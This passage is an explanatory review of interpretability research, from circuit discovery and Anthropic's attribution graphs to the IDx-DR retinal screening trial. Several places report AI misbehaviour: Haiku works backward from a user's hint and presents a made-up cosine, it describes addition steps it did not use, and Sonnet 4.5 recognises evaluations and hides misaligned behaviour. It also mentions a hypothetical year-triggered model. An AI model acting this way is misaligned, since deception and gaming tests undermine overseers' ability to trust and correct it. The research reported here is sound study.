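The resulting circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction and very little from how rare the words were.

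The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one band. When the researchers added these to the core that all conditions shared, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. In the four larger models, the connections that at least three of the five conditions shared were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers also copied the models' internal values from runs on prompts in one band into runs on prompts in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied values at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

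To check that these tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small networks on two rules, with the first token of the prompt signalling which to use. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required answering from a memorised table. In six of these networks, the researchers confirmed separately that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules then shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

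The study extends the XOR result by finding many valid circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also makes the result less worrying, because circuits with different connections were versions of one copying mechanism. But the researchers chose a task that they say involves only one mechanism, so circuits for other tasks might not share one. A smaller repeat on choosing between "is" and "are" gave similar transfer between bands. Unlike Méloux and colleagues, the researchers did not list rival algorithms for each circuit, so the ambiguity about interpretation remains.

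The circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but those extracted with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits inflates their scores. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even those the extraction method discarded. In the largest model, this added 85 percentage points to the measured accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions. A high published score may therefore depend heavily on connections that are not in the circuit.

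### How hard the search is

A network with 100 removable parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years. A practical search therefore needs a method, if one exists, that avoids checking them all.

Many versions of the problem almost certainly have no fast method that works in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many questions about circuits are intractable even for simple layered networks. Such proofs typically show that a problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems that have resisted them for decades. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that the circuit task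 it studies is hard even to approximate.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews and extends similar results for explanations in terms of inputs. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs that fixes the system's answer whatever the other inputs are. For a loan refusal, it might be low income and two missed payments. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and harder still for a neural network, although a person can easily follow a small tree to its answer. Finding the smallest set of inputs that would flip the answer if changed is easy for trees but NP-hard for networks.

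Bassan and colleagues also found that explaining a model's general behaviour can be easier than explaining a single decision. They require only that the chosen inputs preserve the answer with a certain probability. For a single decision, adding an input can lower this probability, so a search that removes inputs one by one can stop while the set still contains inputs that could be removed. When the probability is averaged over all the cases in a fixed dataset, adding an input never lowers it. A fast search can then find a set from which no more inputs can be removed, even for a neural network, though it may not be the smallest such set.

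These proofs concern the hardest network of a given size to explain. Training might rarely produce anything like it, so the proofs don't show that a typical trained network is hard to explain. The difficulty also depends on how small the explanation has to be. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a logical network of six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Part 1 computes *x*₂, parts 2 and 3 each compute *x*₁, parts 4 and 5 each compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and part 6 is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six parts, which always equals *x*₂.

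| Standard | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

In a network with 1,000 parts, meeting the weakest standard takes on the order of ten checks, whereas finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to about a million. But weaker standards allow many explanations. Even subset-minimality allows five circuits in the small network here, since part 1 works alone and either part 2 or part 3 works with either part 4 or part 5. Only the most demanding standard, which requires the smallest circuit, gives a single answer here, and it is also the hardest to compute. In another network,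 several circuits could tie for the smallest.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit can match a network on every image that researchers try and still differ from it on an image that looks almost the same. Hadad and colleagues rule this out for every image within a small distance of chosen ones. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit, treat the two as one larger network, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance on all of these images. Researchers use similar programs to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which a later section covers.

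The researchers tried this on small image classifiers and compared the results with circuits that they had checked only on sample images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the range | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
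| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 10% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found by proof matched throughout the range, as the proof guarantees, and were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. For handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 units, against 13 for the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits would have passed as good explanations if nobody had checked the images in between.

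Despite the worst-case results, Hadad and colleagues could sometimes prove that a circuit in these networks was as small as possible. They searched for groups of parts such that every working circuit must include at least one part from each group. This sets a minimum size, and some of their circuits were exactly that size.

The method depends on verification programs that cannot yet handle the largest models. It also proves only that the circuit agrees with the network near the chosen images. If the network misclassifies a traffic sign, a provably matching circuit will misclassify it too.

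### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from a different random starting point. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

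The researchers then found that each network gives every number in the list a weight, known as attention, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 40, which then has almost no effect on the result. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because it affects the result only when all four numbers are that small.

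Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on a particular network to give a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Understanding the network makes the calculation shorter. The output depends on a weighted average of the numbers in the list, so a network that is right on certain simple lists, which contain at most three different numbers, must also be right on mixtures of them. There are far fewer simple lists than possible lists. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the calculation can also treat many small numbers as a group and use the worst case for that group.

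| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking only the simple lists reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee far more. The last step in the table reduces the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Gross and colleagues found the same overall pattern across 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the shortest type. Some of the most heavily simplified proofs guaranteed only about 28% accuracy for networks that are almost always right.

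The guarantees also measure how good an explanation is. The same type of short proof tended to give a higher guarantee for networks whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely. A wrong or incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the theorem holds for every network of this design. A proof can therefore be valid even if other explanations also fit the network.

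### Why small errors block shorter proofs

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In these transformers the size rule dominates the attention calculation, and its main component is about 600 times as large as the next. The rest looks like noise and does almost no harm in practice, but a proof can't rely on that without an explanation of why the noise is harmless.

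Suppose a calculation leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is usually about 0.1 in size. A proof has to cover the case where all the signs match and the sum is 1 in size. If the result feeds into another calculation that also leaves out terms, the gap between the typical case and the worst case grows.

Gross and colleagues ran into this within a single layer. Attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. To save work, they simplified each table separately, which introduced only small errors. But when they assumed the worst about how those errors might combine, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. Multiplying the full tables would have avoided the problem but saved no work.

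They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, the problem would be much worse in a large language model, which has dozens of layers, as well as types of component that these transformers lack. Their results come from one-layer networks on a toy task, and they acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

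### Estimates from the weights instead of proofs

One way around the problem is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights without guaranteeing the answer. Such an estimate can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel out, as they usually do, rather than assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that helped fund the work on compact proofs, wants to make estimates of this kind.

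The centre judges its estimates against random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. *Competing with sampling* describes a network joined to a detector for catastrophic outputs, so the average reflects how often a catastrophe happens. The centre aims to use an explanation of the network to produce an estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

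Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating the probability of common events, but it works very poorly for rare ones. A million random inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100 million. A failure that almost never happens in testing could become common once conditions change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

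The centre's latest results, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, concern untrained networks with random weights. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. It starts by assuming that the values in each layer follow a bell curve, then tracks the main departures from that curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For events 100 times too rare for sampling to find, its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability.

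These gains don't yet carry over to useful networks. Training can make complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center has ideas for doing this but expects it to be much harder than handling random networks. The method also degrades more with depth than sampling does, and it often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, the centre has offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

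For trained networks, the evidence so far favours importance sampling. This method picks inputs that make a rare output more likely, runs the network on them, and corrects for the biased choice. Hilton and his colleagues compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the networks' internal values beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still.

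### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a practical reply to their own results. Perhaps an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, in which case it doesn't matter how many other explanations would also do this. Engineers often use different models of one system for different purposes.

An explanation can predict a network's answers well as long as it holds for all the inputs that matter. Any of the 85 XOR circuits predicts the network's answer to all four inputs. For image networks, Hadad and colleagues' sampled circuits show how easily an explanation can fit every tested image and fail on a nearby one. Two explanations that give the same predictions on the test images may give different predictions on the next image, and further checking is needed to find out which is right.

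Control is more demanding. In the invented XOR network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ form a perfect circuit. Someone relying on that circuit would expect that, with *h*₂ switched off, the network would answer 1 when both inputs are 1. It would still answer 0, because *h*₃ does the same job as *h*₂. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where other components take over when researchers disable an important one.

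Their copying circuits pass a stricter test. Removing any one of the 75 from its model, while leaving everything else in place, cut accuracy on the task to below 0.5%. The circuits differ in many connections, but each contains enough of the shared core that the model cannot copy without it. Someone who wanted to stop the model copying could therefore remove whichever circuit they found.

Researchers can run this test only on a behaviour they have already identified, and they need to run it on the whole network as well as on the circuit. Suppose a hospital finds that a scan classifier reacts to the make of the scanner and wants to stop it from doing so. A circuit that reproduces the reaction perfectly may cover only one of several routes through the network, so the classifier could still react after engineers disabled the circuit.

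## Large language models: how much of the computation has been traced

People ask large language models for advice about symptoms, contracts and money, and researchers are exploring whether the models can help doctors reach a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration has considered medical devices built on them, as the next section describes. Researchers searched the tiny XOR networks exhaustively, but large language models are too big for that, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces part of the computation behind one answer at a time. Its main test case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

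### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Its attention layers move information between tokens. Its other layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each token. Looking at single MLP units rarely helps explain the computation, because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

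In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from "features", units that are inactive most of the time. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas, and the researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them.

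The replacement does not reproduce the original model perfectly. For Haiku, its average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 22%. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt they study, adding error terms that make up the difference from the original and copying the original's attention patterns. The adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

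The next step is to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms contribute to the output. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection on that prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of the "Texas" feature. The arrows into a feature add up to its whole input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

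The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features inside Haiku and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence for an intermediate step representing the state.

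Many of these interventions are crude. The researchers often set a whole group of features to the opposite of its normal value, which never happens in ordinary use, and they usually intervene at the layers where the effect is largest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training included the kind of altered state that those interventions create. Reversed feature values would probably fail the second condition.

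### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest case, because researchers can check what a feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for 36 + 59 shows Haiku working out the sum's rough size and last digit separately. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

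The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries because no unit can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Each unit adds separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 equals its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4. A unit that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5.

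Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths, although the graph was better at predicting which path an intervention would disrupt than what Haiku would answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku kept the rough size of the sum but answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

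Lindsey and colleagues found the same table entry active in a context that does not look like addition, a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995 (1959 + 36). When they swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A circuit found on one kind of prompt can evidently be used for other tasks, which a graph of the original prompt does not show.

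When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but Haiku had not used it. The graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

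### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the rest is hidden in the error terms, which influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80% of the input to the most important nodes. The score was 61% on a stricter measure that counts only complete explanations. The graphs explain less of the computation on unusual prompts. When Haiku refused a request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

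Attention is a larger gap. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku chose option B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the signals causing each attention decision without using a replacement model.

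The graphs also show only active features, although inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it made up an answer, someone would have to know why those features were inactive.

Each graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so researchers can't attribute even this simple behaviour to a single part of the model. Researchers have mostly found it difficult to combine graphs into a general account.

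Even the part of the computation that the graphs do show matches the real model only partly. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 is a perfect match) with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and its adjusted copy, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers, so long chains of steps are less certain than short ones. As with the small networks, more than one circuit may fit the same behaviour.

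Anthropic adds that the work takes hours even for short prompts. Other groups have made it easier to repeat. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of nodes, and was tested on open models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Automation saves labour but cannot recover anything missing from the graph. Human labels are unreliable too. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several of the addition features from sample texts alone, and they expect the problem to be worse in areas less orderly than arithmetic.

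### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is the easiest causal explanation to obtain and the one most users see. It can be partly causal, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But a model can also compute things that never appear in the text, and the text can describe steps that did not produce the answer.

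Lindsey and colleagues tested this with two maths problems. The first required finding the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the graph showed Haiku doing so. The second required finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5. Haiku could not readily compute the cosine, but the user had mentioned getting a final answer of 4. The graph showed Haiku dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then writing 0.8 as though it were the cosine.

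To check this, the researchers changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's written steps changed every time to reach the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, Haiku always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This check doesn't require access to the model's internals, but someone must first suspect that the hint influenced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, and they call the example somewhat artificial. They also could not explain why Haiku used the hint, because that depended on attention.

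Two 2026 papers take up the idea that unfaithful reasoning leaves a general trace that software could detect. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* builds a circuit graph for sentences of a model's reasoning and compares it with what the model wrote. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* studies models that answer from documents they have looked up. In that study, correct answers tended to have deep, well-connected graphs and unfaithful answers fragmented ones, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell them apart by graph structure alone. Both approaches are limited by what the graphs leave out.

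Anthropic's later work suggests why a model's reports would be incomplete. Its July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of internal representations, but that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic, according to the summary in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of the company's research.

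Some answers come with no written reasoning to check. Haiku named Austin without writing anything about Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it routinely takes several unwritten intermediate steps. An attribution graph can recover some of those steps.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

The best-known case for understanding models thoroughly is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that people who cannot see how a model works cannot predict or rule out harmful behaviour. Testing is less useful than usual for detecting deception, because a deceptive model would try to look honest in tests. He also thinks better explanations would allow AI to be used where mistakes are very harmful or where the law requires reasons for a decision, as with mortgages.

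Amodei compares the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's problems. In April 2025 he bet on reaching it within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at best. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues in reply that this research is unlikely to produce highly reliable safeguards.

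In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott regard language models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

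Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier methods. One popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding units involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those units explained less of the model's behavior when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can detect and adjust without a full account of the mechanism.

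The compression argument is strong against a complete causal account, which a person could not take in, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which are meant to leave out most of the model. The verdict that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" also seems too harsh. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford lists practical gains, including an image classifier that set a record in 2013 after researchers used an attribution method to improve it.

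In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team found progress disappointing, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length or use tools. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are related to Anthropic's replacement models. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

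The team's leader, Neel Nanda, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting things nobody had expected, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. He had earlier told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards.

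Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt describing a test with those on a prompt describing a real user, then subtracted the difference while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the original score was misleading, even though nobody had explained how Sonnet recognised tests.

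DeepMind's team wants researchers to judge explanations by their record of helping people with tasks such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model. The team does not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless.

Some researchers think this standard will displace the goal of understanding models. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if methods are judged only by whether they improve some score, researchers will stop asking whether anyone has learned how the model works. Its example is a recent method that uses one language model to describe another's internal values in words. The method's developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of those values led to a given description, and that the describing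 model could report structure that isn't there.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that knowing why a safety method works helps predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may differ greatly from current ones. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker tests.

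A commenter replies that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, researchers must know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, so they would still need to understand the whole model. Gao does not answer this objection in his essay. His best evidence comes from models that researchers built to be easier to understand.

### Models built to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which makes the computation easier to trace. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

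One circuit determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers could draw all 12 of its nodes and the 9 connections between them. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which kind. An attention step then copies the kind to the end of the text.

A second circuit provides some of the field's most direct evidence that an explanation can reveal an error before a test does. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a ten-token example, a simple list with one open bracket would average 0.1 and a nested list with two would average 0.2. But a nested list of 40 tokens would average only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model did make this mistake,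 as did ordinary models of similar ability.

These sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the leading models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. The researchers have early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model.

The circuits also cover only tasks that the researchers picked. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled single weights and asked when each one matters. They set each weight to zero, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only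 everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to keep working on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary general model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly makes weights easier to explain, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the most readable model still had no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. In ordinary models, weights may be the wrong thing to describe because concepts are spread across many weights, so the 0.4% figure is a poor guide to what other methods could explain.

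### What this covers in medical advice

Researchers have so far explained parts of single behaviours in the models that people use. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a textbook case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked what other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and blood pressure most strongly influenced the features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis with active features in the graph.

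A doctor can recognise this as sensible reasoning, and the intervention shows that the pre-eclampsia features helped produce the question. The intervention does not show what Haiku would do with a less typical patient. Lindsey and colleagues warn against using such a trace to justify trusting medical answers without an expert.

Another of their cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The features for heart failure had an obvious source in the swollen ankles. But the features for a possible heart attack also contributed to the suggestion, and they received only weak input from any of the symptoms. Asking about chest pain helps distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether that was why Haiku suggested it.

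## Screening for diabetic eye disease: authorisation by clinical trial

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. The main evidence was a trial with 900 participants, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

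Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels, and more than 24,000 Americans lose their vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx designed its screening software for primary care offices, whose staff can photograph a patient's eyes during an ordinary visit.

### A design that doctors can partly follow

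Staff take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the centre of vision. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs and indicates whether to retake them. Separate algorithms then detect the signs that eye doctors use, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of these detectors are neural networks that IDx trained on more than a million patches of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a result, either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

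Abràmoff and colleagues call this design "physiologically plausible". They argue that it lowers the risk of racial bias because the signs of the disease are the same in everyone. They also argue that overlapping detectors make the system less sensitive to small changes in an image. These are reasons to expect the software to work, but they do not explain how a detector recognises bleeding or how the last algorithm weighs the evidence.

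Knowing the software's design did help in interpreting one result. The software gave fewer false alarms for people over 65 than for younger people, and Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that this is because a shiny membrane in younger eyes can look like exudates. They would have had little reason to suspect this without knowing that the software has an exudate detector.

### What the trial measured

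The trial enrolled people at ten primary care sites from January to July 2017. Participants were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

After each IDx-DR result, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and a scan of retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. The trial treated their grades as the correct answers, or reference standard. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

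IDx had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, since the trial only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%.

| | Correct results | Estimate | 95% interval | Target | Minimum to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
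| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw fractions because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for a change partway through the trial, when the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The whole interval for specificity is above the target. The interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial is good evidence that the software finds more than three-quarters of cases but does not establish whether it meets the target.

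Most of the 25 missed cases were less urgent. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Its results were also consistent in a separate study, in which operators photographed 24 people ten times each and the result varied for only one of them.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the reference standard. The laboratory's experts had graded the same photographs that the software analysed, while the trial's experts had better ones that could show disease outside the area covered by the software's images. In three earlier studies using the same grading scale, eye doctors had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, all below the software's 87%. This comparison is rough because the trial itself did not test eye doctors against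 the software.

### Patients without a usable result

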